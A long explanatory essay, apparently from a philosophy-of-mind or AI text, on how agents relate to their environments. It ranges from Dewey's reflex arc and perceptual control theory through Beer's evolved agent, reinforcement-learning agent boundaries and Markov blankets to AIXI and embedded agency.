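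His solution borrows from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to know how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine carried a complete miniature of itself, the miniature would need its own miniature, and so on. Von Neumann gave the machine a blueprint instead. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the machine as having a constructor, a copier and a controller. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, then has the constructor build a new set of all three parts by following one copy. The new machine keeps the other copy. The blueprint describes the three parts but doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without following its instructions.

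Szangolies imagines such self-copying patterns in a brain that works like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Outside stimuli alter the conditions on the grid, and the patterns best suited to those conditions survive, so the surviving patterns carry information about the world. Each pattern can use its own description to build a copy, and Szangolies thinks it could use the same information to guide the body. He compares such a pattern to "a picture that can look at itself". He offers this only as an account of intentionality and doubts that it would produce conscious experience.

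The weak point is how a pattern that describes itself comes to be about something else, such as an apple. Szangolies relies on selection for this. When a reader suggested that selection would favour patterns that copy the outside world more precisely, he saw a danger of circularity, since choosing the better match seems to require already having a representation of the world. Blind selection avoids that danger because unsuitable patterns disappear without anything comparing them with the world. But then something must ensure that patterns which do well on the grid also steer the body well, since a pattern could otherwise spread there even if it made the agent walk into walls.

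The doorway robot doesn't need self-copying patterns, because its motor can use the doorway signal without having to understand it. Szangolies is concerned with more capable agents. To have the goal of climbing Mount Everest, he says, one must be able to think about it, and people can do this at home, with no stimulus from the mountain reaching them.

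## Perception and action as a closed loop

The doorway-finding robot started with those eight brightness values partly because it had turned its camera towards that wall, which its edge units don't explain. The thermostat table similarly listed five readings as though the heater had no effect on them, but in a real room the heater warms the air, and this changes later readings.

Some psychologists and roboticists think this omission is a serious fault in any description that runs from stimulus to response. In such a description, the agent seems to wait for the world to act on it before reacting, so the whole agent is still a passive recipient even if there is no little man inside. They instead describe perception and action as a loop, in which an agent's actions affect what it senses as much as its sensations affect what it does.

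### The child and the candle

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey objected to the chain from sensation to movement before behaviourism existed. Psychologists had borrowed from physiology the idea of a reflex arc, in which a sensation comes in, something happens in the centre, and a movement goes out. A familiar example was a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, burns a finger and pulls back. On the usual account, the light is the stimulus for reaching and the burn for pulling back.

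Dewey accepts this as a rough practical description. But he argues that the episode begins with looking, in which movements of the eyes, head and body help to determine what the child sees. She has to keep looking at the candle as she reaches, to guide her hand, and if her eyes wander, her arm takes up another task. The burn then changes what she sees from a bright light to a light that hurts. Dewey concludes that the process is "a circuit, not an arc".

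Dewey's other main example is a loud, unexpected noise. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had divided the reaction to it into a "receiving consciousness", an involuntary shift of attention, and a muscular reaction such as running away. Dewey complains that this ignores what the person was doing beforehand. The noise is a different experience for someone who is reading, hunting, keeping watch on a lonely night or doing a chemistry experiment. Hearing also takes activity, since it depends on head position and muscle tension in the ear. And a person who runs away is still listening, because the aim of running is to get rid of the sound.

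For Dewey, "stimulus" and "response" name the roles events play in reaching some end, and one event can play both. Turning towards a faint noise is a response to it, but it also helps produce the clearer sound that follows. Dewey says the same is true of a self-binding reaper, a harvesting machine that ties up what it cuts, so the roles don't require consciousness.

Dewey doesn't deny that the noise comes first if we mean only a "mere nervous shock or physical event". But how the noise sounds to the listener and what it leads to depend on the listener's earlier activity. The reader and the hunter get the same physical stimulus in different internal states, like the thermostat at its first two readings. An internal state can therefore account for this half of Dewey's point, but not for the other half, which is that an agent's activity helps determine which stimuli reach it. That also depends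 on how the environment responds.

### Keeping a sensation steady

Engineers had exact descriptions of such loops by the middle of the twentieth century. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) applied these descriptions to people, an approach now called perceptual control theory.

Its basic unit is a control system, which acts to keep a sensed quantity near a reference value. Let v be the quantity in the environment, r the reference value and d any outside disturbance. With o for the observation and a for the action, as before, the loop is

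o = F(v)

e = r − o

a = G(e)

v = E(a, d)

The sensor, F, turns the quantity, v, into an observation. A comparator subtracts the observation from the reference value to get the error, e. The output function, G, turns the error into an action, and the environment, E, combines the action with the disturbance to give a new value of v. The feedback must be negative, meaning the action must reduce the error that produced it.

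Suppose a heater with adjustable power has a reference value of 20 degrees and an accurate sensor, so that o = v. For each degree of error, it heats the room to 49 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so a = 49e and v = a + d, where d is the outdoor temperature. Solving the equations gives

v = (49 × 20 + d) / 50

If it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 19.8. The error is 0.2, which makes the heater add 9.8 degrees. If the outdoor temperature falls to 0, the room settles at 19.6, and the heater adds 19.6 degrees. The ten-degree fall outside cools the room by only 0.2 degrees. Some error has to remain, because with no error the heater would turn off. As Powers and colleagues explain, the remaining error is just large enough to keep the output going.

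The heater senses only the indoor temperature, which hardly changes when the temperature outside drops by 10 degrees. Someone who recorded only the weather and the heater's output would find that the drop produced 9.8 degrees of extra heating, and might mistake the cold weather for a stimulus to which the heater responds. In a better insulated house, the same heater would use less power in the same weather. Powers, in *The Control of Perception* (1973), sums up the theory by saying that behaviour is the process by which organisms control their own sensory input.

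Nothing in the loop has to observe the temperature, since the comparator only subtracts. The reference value is a likelier place for a homunculus, because something has to set it. In the 1960 paper, higher control systems set the reference values of lower ones. When a person uses a stick to keep a spot of light on a target, for example, one system compares the positions of the spot and the target and outputs a reference value for the stick's position. The system that controls the stick then sets reference values for muscle tension.

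The chain of higher loops setting reference values for lower ones has to end somewhere. A person sets the heater's dial, and evolution or learning could set the highest reference values in an animal. But in the preface to his 1973 book, Powers says that humans also have something left over, "visible in the model only as a ghost", which he identifies with awareness and the self. He thinks this ghost is a natural part of a human being, though the loop equations would work just as well without it.

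Powers and colleagues also write of control systems that feedback signals are "the only reality they can perceive". This makes each system sound like Ryle's prisoner, who has to learn about the world from flickers on his cell wall. Powers and colleagues admit that the wording is anthropomorphic but consider it essential when the systems are ourselves. For the heater, at least, we can leave out perception and say that its output depends on its sensor.

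### Each system in the other's equations

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, offers a more general description, which doesn't need a reference value or a comparator. A dynamical system is a set of variables with a rule for how they change over time. Beer treats the agent and its environment as two such systems that affect each other. If x with the subscript A stands for the agent's state and x with the subscript E for the environment's, the rules have the form

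ẋ_A = A(x_A, S(x_E))

ẋ_E = E(x_E, M(x_A))

The dots mean rates of change. S is the effect of the environment's state on how the agent changes, and M is the effect of the agent's state on how the environment changes. In this description, sensing is just the presence of S(x_E) in the agent's equation. The agent and the environment both change continuously, so there is no moment when the observation has arrived but the action has not begun.

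Other theories make the loop part of what perception is. The psychologist James Gibson thought that as an observer moves, some relations in the pattern of light stay constant while others change, and that perceiving means detecting the constant ones. An observer who can do this does not need to reconstruct the scene from a still picture. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001 that perceiving depends on practical mastery of how sensations change with movement. For example, we learn that a sponge is soft by squeezing it and feeling how it gives way.

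These views differ on whether the perceiver has to produce the movement itself. Gibson said that passive head movements should be enough to reveal the constant relations. Many researchers who follow O'Regan and Noë think that a perceiver has to learn the patterns by moving itself, a claim that experiments can test.

### Kittens in a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known test in 1963. They reared ten pairs of kittens in the dark, then put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism linked it to the other, which rode in a small carrier. The two kittens therefore saw much the same changing scene, but only one produced the changes by walking. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop at one edge and an apparently deep drop at the other. The active kittens distinguished the two edges,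 while the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding in the carrier had just made the passive kittens less willing to move. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kittens later succeeded on the cliff with the first eye and failed with the second, which a general reluctance to move can't explain.

Attention is a better rival explanation. In 1988, Walk and colleagues studied kittens that couldn't walk around. Some watched toy cars racing on a track, and others could operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to distinguish depth, but kittens with similar exposure to light and no extra reason to pay attention did not. So walking isn't necessary for learning to distinguish depth, although the successful kittens could still move their heads and choose where to look.

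Studies of people have given mixed results too. Held and colleagues found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted when they walked around, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair or when they moved the wheelchair themselves. This suggests that causing the movement isn't enough and that the kind of movement matters. But other laboratories found adaptation in people who moved passively or didn't move at all.

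These experiments are good evidence that an animal's own activity helps it learn to use its eyes. They are weaker evidence that perception consists in activity, since something can be necessary for learning a skill without being part of the skill. They also don't show that an animal that has learned to see depth must keep moving to see it.

### An agent that tells circles from diamonds

A simulated agent and its surroundings can be simple enough to record completely, which nobody can do with a kitten. Beer analyses such an agent in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). Its task is to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, and it can move only left and right. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray measures the distance to whatever it hits. The rays feed seven sensory neurons, which connect through five further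 neurons to two motor neurons.

An evolutionary algorithm, not Beer, set the strengths of the network's connections and the neurons' other settings. It varied these values and kept the versions that ended up closest to the circles and farthest from the diamonds. After 80 generations, the best agent averaged 97.08 percent on 10,000 random trials, scored by its final distance from the object.

Sensing is one term in the model's equations. The state of sensory neuron i changes according to

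τ ṡᵢ = −sᵢ + Iᵢ(x, y; α)

Here τ sets how slowly the neuron responds, x and y give the object's position relative to the agent, and α gives its shape. The term I is zero if the ray doesn't reach the object and grows as the object gets closer. The difference between the outputs of the motor neurons sets the agent's sideways speed, which changes x and therefore I, closing the loop.

The agent first moves until the object is roughly overhead, then passes back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the passes get smaller until the agent stops in the centre, but if it is a diamond, the agent eventually moves far away. The agent responds mainly to width. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and for a variety of shapes the agent switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.

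To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different points in the fall. As the swap was made later, its effect on the outcome disappeared and returned several times, and the agent wasn't firmly committed until it had almost finished responding. If the agent had decided at one moment, swaps before then would have changed the outcome and later ones would not. There is therefore no single moment at which we could say the agent has received a circle.

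Beer also held objects still at various distances above the agent. At one fairly close distance, the agent correctly centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At a still closer distance, it did the opposite. This didn't matter in normal trials, because by the time an object got that close, the agent would usually have caught the circle or moved away from the diamond. But it shows that the network doesn't contain a rule that correctly sorts objects at every distance. Beer concludes that the ability to tell the shapes apart belongs to the coupled system of network, body and environment, not to the network alone.

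The analysis led to predictions that just watching the agent would not have suggested. It implied that the agent would mistakenly catch diamonds within certain ranges of width beyond any it had encountered, and further simulations confirmed this. It also implied, correctly, that briefly cutting one connection between two neurons during the last pass would make the agent avoid circles.

The cut connection is a reason to be careful with Beer's conclusion, though. The algorithm changed only the network, and most random networks in the same body would presumably fail at the task. Asking where the discrimination "really" takes place confuses the question of why this agent succeeds where another fails with the question of how it succeeds. The answer to the first is in the agent's network, but the answer to the second has to include the falling object and the agent's movements.

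Beer found no neurons that detect circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of the five middle neurons stands for the object's width. The network must still carry some trace of the shape, because the agent couldn't catch one object and avoid the other unless its motor neurons behaved differently in the two cases by the end. These findings come from a single agent, the best from fourteen runs, and Beer says that nobody has yet checked whether others solve the task in a similar way.

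### The same rules written as a loop

A defender of the stimulus-process-response description can reply that it was never limited to a one-way chain. The agent's rules are s′ = u(s, o) and a = p(s, o). We need only add two rules for the environment, whose state we can call w:

o = g(w)

w′ = h(w, a)

The observation now depends on the environment, which depends on the agent's last action. These four rules form a loop, and the standard diagram of agent and environment has always had arrows in both directions. Critics of the chain also use this kind of mathematics. For example, Weinstein et al. (2022) represent the environment, body and nervous system as inseparable parts of a "coupled transition system", in a model meant to suit theories that treat perception as activity.

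Powers would object to the separate steps. He complains that psychologists usually analyse feedback as a sequence in which a stimulus causes a response, the response causes a new stimulus, and so on. This can go wrong with the heater. Suppose the outdoor temperature drops from 10 to 0, and we let the room and the heater take turns responding fully to each other. The heater is still adding 9.8 degrees, so the room falls to 9.8. The error is now 10.2, so the heater adds almost 500 degrees.

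The error arises because the steps are too large. If the room moves a hundredth of the way towards its final temperature at each step, it goes from 19.8 to 19.7, then 19.65, then 19.625, and settles at 19.6, which matches the loop equations. Anyone who simulates Beer's agent on a digital computer also has to divide time into small steps. The loop and the chain can therefore describe the same systems to any accuracy we need, as long as the chain includes the environment's rules.

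The difference in emphasis still matters in practice. Testing Beer's network on a fixed recording of sensor values would remove the movements its success depends on. Similarly, when two situations look alike but call for different responses, a reactive agent, which has no internal state, may be able to move until they no longer look alike. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, by van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, investigates an earlier finding that suggests this. If we looked only at the agent's rules, we might conclude that it must fail in such situations.

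Calling a system "dynamical" doesn't explain much by itself either. Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, grants that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The 2003 analysis is informative because it shows which variables affect which, and how strongly.

Closing the loop doesn't get rid of the homunculus either. A pilot who flies through cloud by watching the instruments and moving the controls is in a closed loop with the aeroplane, and is certainly an observer. To describe a loop without an observer, we still have to show that simple parts can carry out the agent's rules, as we did with the chain. The loop does correct the impression that the agent just waits for its observations.

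### Planning about things that are absent

Szangolies's example of someone at home thinking about Mount Everest is a problem for theories that explain behaviour by continuous contact with the environment, because no loop connects the person with the mountain. Beer's agent never faces this difficulty because the object is always in front of it. Clark calls the 2003 paper "a tour de force" of detailed modelling in his commentary on it, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. But Clark and Josefa Toribio had argued in 1995 that some tasks are "representation-hungry", and Beer concedes some truth in the complaint that catching circles isn't one of them.

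Beer answers that an agent needs only an internal state to go beyond its present stimuli. With one, it can respond to what happened earlier and carry out a sequence of actions without further prompting. He adds that few people would call every internal state a representation, since physical systems in general have them. This is a fair reply about simple delays. Hunter's rats, for example, could remember which box had been lit partly by keeping their bodies turned towards it, and that posture is hardly a picture of the box.

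Planning requires more than this. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two corridors before setting off on a trip it has never made. To choose the shorter route, it needs internal states that vary with the lengths of the corridors and that it can combine in a new way while standing still. If changing one of those states would change its choice, there seems to be little reason not to call them representations.

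The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to do without internal representations. Around 1990 he built robots from layers of simple reactions. In one, Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", so a robot could look at the world whenever it needed to know something. But a later robot, Toto, built a graph of the places it had visited, and Brooks himself said that it had a map. Müller concludes that Brooks's robots are distinctive for lacking a central controller, and that they have about as much representation as traditional AI.

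Brooks wanted to get rid of the idea of an agent inside the machine that works on its representations. One can drop that agent and keep the map, as with the vacuum cleaner's grid of the floor. Some defenders of the loop already accept something like this. In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) hold that perception and action continually shape each other, but they also say that perception is "bound to the here-and-now" and that cognition makes up for this by anticipating. Some theories they cite hold that an agent anticipates by running an internal simulation.

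We can write such a simulation with the same four rules. The delivery robot replaces g and h with stored approximations and sends possible actions to these instead of to its wheels. The approximations produce simulated observations of corridors the robot hasn't entered. Each simulated observation sets the next state through u, as a camera observation would, so the simulation needs no inner observer.

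## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

The delivery robot's simulated observations come from its own memory, so if the agent is the whole robot, it doesn't receive them from outside. But we could also define the agent as only the part that chooses a corridor, and treat the stored model of the corridors as part of its environment. That agent receives simulated observations from its environment just as it receives camera images. The robot works the same way whichever way we draw the line between agent and environment.

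Saying that an agent receives something assumes a line between the agent and its environment, because the thing has to start on one side and have an effect on the other. Poole and Mackworth treat a robot's body as part of the agent, while Kuipers treats it as part of the environment. If every agent had one true boundary, at least one of these descriptions would be mistaken, so it matters whether people find an agent's boundary or choose it.

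### The limit of control

By a well-known rule from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, quoted in the online notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the boundary is "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". We may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, so knowing about something doesn't make it part of the agent. The calculation of an agent's reward also counts as external, however well the agent understands it.

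The rule usually puts the boundary inside a robot's or animal's body, as Sutton and Barto remark in a passage quoted in *The definition of self*, an online forum discussion. A robot's program can send any command to the motors, but the wheels may not turn if they are deep in mud. The program also can't decide what the sensors will read, so the motors, wheels and sensors all belong to the environment.

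Memory is harder to place. The thermostat's stored bit always copies the last reading, so the thermostat can't set it to anything else, but the thermostat's own wiring makes the copy. The bit could belong to the agent or to the environment, depending on how "absolute control" is interpreted.

We also can't ask what an agent controls until we have decided what the agent is. Suppose one program in a robot plans routes and another steers. The route is an action if the agent is the planner, but an observation if the agent is the steering program. Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that a complicated robot may contain many agents. Their rule is better for checking a proposed boundary than for finding one.

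Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can also shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. A beginner at the piano presses one key and listens for the result, while an expert may treat a whole phrase as a single action. Jin, Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Build generally reusable agent-environment interaction models*, wanted to reuse what an agent had learned in earlier tasks. They thought it would be difficult to extract a model of the agent alone, because its boundary could change from task to task, so they modelled the interaction between agent and environment instead.

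### One program with two best scores

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that some basic quantities in reinforcement learning change depending on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. For example, programs that learn to play Atari games often shrink the screen image first, and we can count that step as part of the environment or part of the agent.

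A smaller example, close to one of Jiang's, makes the effect easy to calculate. A sensor outputs x or y with equal probability. After x, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0. After y, the rewards are reversed. But the program merges the two readings into a single symbol, z, before it chooses.

If we draw the line before the merging, the agent's observation is x or y. The best rule is to go left after x and right after y, which earns on average

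½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

If we draw the line after the merging, the observation is always z. Any rule now makes the right choice half the time, so the best average is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

The actual program earns 0.5 wherever we draw the line. Jiang makes the same distinction in general. The boundary doesn't affect the average reward of a fixed policy, because we can run the policy and average what it earns, but it does affect which policy is best and how much reward that policy would earn.

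This causes trouble for theorems that guarantee how well a learning program will do. Jiang's simplest case has two equally likely situations, one paying 1 and the other 0, with only one available action. The program predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. If the two situations count as the same observation, this prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If they count as different observations, each prediction is off by 0.5, giving a mean squared error of 0.25. The theorem then guarantees only

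0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

This guarantee is useless because the reward is never below 0. The program will average 0.5 under either description because it has no choice of action. Jiang develops an alternative analysis whose guarantees stay the same wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn.

Moving the line can also make an expert a bad teacher. Suppose earlier moves affect how likely the sensor is to output x rather than y at the end. An expert who can tell x from y will earn 1 either way, so the earlier moves don't matter to it. A learner who gets only z should use those moves to make x as likely as possible and then go left, which it won't learn by copying the expert.

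An agent also can't always work out from its experience what lies outside its boundary. Jiang proves that if there are so many possible readings that none occurs twice in the data, no method can reliably distinguish random rewards from rewards determined by the reading. Someone who could return to the same situation and try again would soon find out. An engineer can often do this in a simulation by saving and restoring the computer's memory. But that also restores the random number generator, so every "random" event happens again in the same way. If the agent could observe the generator, the best possible agent would predict every one of these events.

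Where to draw the boundary depends on what the engineer can change. In the x and y example, the best score any program could get is 1 from the sensor's output and 0.5 from the merged output. An engineer who can rewrite the merging step should aim for 1, but if the merging happens in a chip she can't change, the best she can aim for is 0.5.

### Memory on the other side of the line

We can move the thermostat's memory bit outside the agent in the same way. The agent now observes a pair, the stored bit and the present reading. In the five-step run, it gets the pairs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It turns on the heater only for (1, 1), so the heater is off, on, off, off and on, as before. But this agent has no internal state, because the environment stores the earlier reading.

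The method works for any agent with an internal state. If we put the storage outside the agent, its observation becomes (s, o) and its action becomes (s′, a), so it writes down s′ at each step and gets it back at the next. An agent whose only input is the present reading still couldn't produce the thermostat's run, so when we call an agent memoryless, we have to say which inputs it has.

Each time we move the line between agent and environment inwards, the smaller agent does less, so the regress of inner observers does not return. We could even draw the line around a single switch, which would receive a voltage.

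People use external memory all the time, as when they fold the corner of a page to mark their place. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, investigated whether learning agents do something similar. In their model, a transduction function, τ, converts the signals available in the environment, x, into the observation that the agent gets:

o = τ(x)

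In some experiments, τ cropped an image to the area around the agent. Martin and colleagues count τ as part of the environment, although the designer chooses it, as one might choose a robot's camera. This puts the boundary between agent and environment after the cropping. If the boundary came before the cropping, the agent would receive the whole image and ignore most of it.

They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation occurred earlier. In their example, Alice sees a folded page only if she has already seen it unfolded. They prove that we can drop at least one observation from any history containing an artifact without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

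In their experiments, simulated agents had to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and every other move earned nothing. In some runs, the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground, and in others no path was visible. The simpler agents estimated the value of each action by multiplying the pixels they saw by learned weights and adding the results. The researchers varied the number of weights per action from 16 to 576 and tested each version with 30 random sets of starting weights.

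An agent with 16 weights per action and a visible path earned more in total than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, the simpler agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. Martin and colleagues treat the difference in weights as an upper limit on how much memory the environment supplied, so the path in the first comparison supplied at most 48 weights per action. Agents with 256 weights that saw less helpful markings, either a randomly drawn path or a few geometric landmarks, matched or beat agents with 400 weights that saw neither.

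These results show that useful surroundings can make up for a smaller agent, but not all of them concern memory. The experimenters drew the shortest path, so it wasn't a record of anything the agent had done. A signpost reduces how much a traveller needs to know, but we wouldn't normally call it part of the traveller's memory. The definition of an artifact is also broad. If a robot always starts in the same hall, anything it can see only in other rooms counts as an artifact, because seeing it guarantees that the robot saw the hall earlier. The number of weights is an imperfect measure of memory too, because it set the size of the area these agents could see, so an agent with 16 weights saw only 4 by 4 pixels.

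In a further experiment, which is closer to ordinary memory, the agent left a gradually fading trail as it moved. It was not rewarded for leaving the trail or following it. Agents with 256 weights per action met the researchers' test for external memory, but the evidence for agents with 400 fell short of the researchers' usual statistical threshold. These agents receive the trail as a stimulus if it is in the environment, but if we count it as part of the agent, it is an internal state like the thermostat's bit.

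### Agency relative to a frame

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning has standard mathematical models of an environment but no agreed model of an agent. Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What is an agent?* discusses the boundary between the two using the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. We could reasonably count the stick as part of the agent or part of the environment. When the person taps it along a pavement in the dark to detect the kerb, it works like part of the body, but when they run a finger along it to find a crack, they are examining part of the environment.

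Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that we can attribute it only relative to a reference frame with four parts:

1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings.
2. A reference, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions.
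3. A principle for deciding whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal.
4. A standard for which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Goals are harder to identify, because we can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees as having that goal. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward that is zero in every situation, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are worth attributing. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program with a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule stays the same.

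Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that if we move the boundary, we pick out a different system, so naturally we may get a different agent. They answer that the boundary is only one of the four parts of their case, and the other three depend on choices too.

The objection seems correct, and their answer doesn't refute it. The population of France depends on whether we include its overseas territories, but this doesn't make either total a matter of opinion. Likewise, the thermostat with its memory bit is one system, which has an internal state, and the part that only compares two bits is another, which doesn't. Once we have said which system we mean, whether it has an internal state is a matter of fact.

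The claim that agency is relative therefore rests on the other three parts, which support it unequally. The question about adapting has two answers mainly because "adapt" has two meanings, and we can avoid the problem by saying which we mean. The case about goals is stronger, because watching a system can never rule out every alternative goal. Even so, Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. They mention that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would be a reason to prefer some frames to others.

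We need only the boundary from the frame to decide what an agent receives. For example, we can say that a thermostat receives a reading without settling whether it has a goal.

### Which variables to include

Abel and colleagues base their point about causal variables on a method for detecting agents by experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

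0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. It will start heading left, so it counts as an agent.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training of a reinforcement learning program as part of an agent, but they generally don't count the finished program as an agent if its policy can no longer change. This definition is narrower than the usual one in AI.

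The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. If a model includes all three, their method labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings its goal. The method labels the thermometer a decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and a goal if the model leaves out whether the readings are correct. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, since someone did decide to make the thermometer and someone did want the blueprint to produce it.

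*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more serious difficulty. The method requires the experimenter to label some variables as mechanisms, which control how other variables behave. It detects an agent in a model of the mouse's situation that has these labels, but none in essentially the same causal model without them. A different answer is reasonable when a model leaves out the blueprint, because the model then contains less information. Removing a label loses no information about the mouse, so the different answer looks like a fault in the method rather than evidence that agency is relative. The 2024 paper avoids the problem by defining goal-directedness for ordinary causal models, which don't need the labels.

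### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that nature supplies the boundary. His proposal uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s for reasoning about networks of probabilities. Let I stand for a set of internal variables, E for the external ones, and B for those in between. B is a Markov blanket if

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) p(E | B)

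Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside, or vice versa.

For example, suppose each domino in a row usually, but not always, knocks over the next. If we know whether the tenth domino fell, learning whether the first fell won't help us predict the twentieth. The tenth domino is a Markov blanket between those on either side.

Friston divides the blanket of a living thing into sensory and active states. The outside affects the inside only through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through the active states. The standard example is a cell's membrane. Friston argues that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings has a blanket, and that its internal states behave as if they were inferring what lies outside from the sensory states. On this account, an organism receives something when an external event changes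 its sensory states, and the boundary this influence crosses is a natural one.

Whether a blanket exists still depends on which variables we consider. Suppose the thermostat's room stays either cold or warm for two minutes, the heater is disconnected, and the sensor is right nine times out of ten. Take the memory bit, which is a copy of the previous reading, as the inside, the room as the outside and the present reading as the proposed blanket. If the present reading is 1, the memory bit is 1 with probability 0.9 in a cold room but only 0.1 in a warm one. The room's state therefore helps us predict the memory bit even when we know the present reading, so the present reading is not a blanket. The present and previous readings together are a blanket, because the previous reading already determines the memory bit. In more recent work, Friston allows for this by considering how the blanket's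 states change over time, rather than their values at one moment.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that this literature mistakes a modelling tool for something that physically exists. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help scientists calculate with a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between organisms and their environments. A scientist can find a Pearl blanket in a diagram of almost anything. Concluding that an organism ends there requires further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't provide.

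The domino example supports this criticism. The tenth domino meets the definition of a blanket, but nobody thinks the dominoes after it are an agent. An animal also has many blankets, around its cells and organs as well as around its whole body, and the equation doesn't determine which of them is the edge of the animal.

Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied to this kind of criticism in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They argue that the theory is a model of systems that look as if they are modelling their surroundings, so using it does not confuse a model with the world. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics. But if a blanket belongs to a scientist's model, it can't show that the organism had that boundary before anyone modelled it.

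Defenders of Markov blankets have a better reply. Once the variables are fixed, the scientist doesn't get to choose which of them are conditionally independent. If a cell's membrane tears, chemicals can pass straight through the hole, and a model that allows only for the usual channels will make bad predictions. Data can therefore show that a proposed boundary is wrong, but not that it is the only right one. The two readings are a blanket for the thermostat's memory, and the thermostat's outer surface may be a blanket for the whole device. Which boundary to use depends on whether we want to explain the memory or the whole thermostat.

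## Observation by an agent that is part of the world

Wherever we draw the line between a thermostat and its environment, the parts on both sides are in the same room. The heater that warms the air could also overheat and melt the thermostat's wiring. The usual mathematics of agents leaves out such damage because it lets only observations and actions cross the line. This simplification is easiest to see in AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

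### AIXI and the video game player

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, and no computer could run it exactly. After each action, a, it gets an observation, o, and a reward, r, which this literature together calls a percept. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight of a possible sequence of percepts is

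w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum runs over the programs that would output those percepts, given AIXI's actions. At step k, AIXI plans ahead to a final step m and chooses

aₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) w

Each sum runs over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action to take after them.

For example, suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The longer one gives 0 for left and 3 for right. If only the next step matters, left scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4 and right scores 4 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI goes left. If it then receives a reward of 0, the shorter program was wrong, and AIXI drops it.

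In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. They call such agents "dualistic" because the agent and its environment are made of different stuff and interact only through fixed channels.

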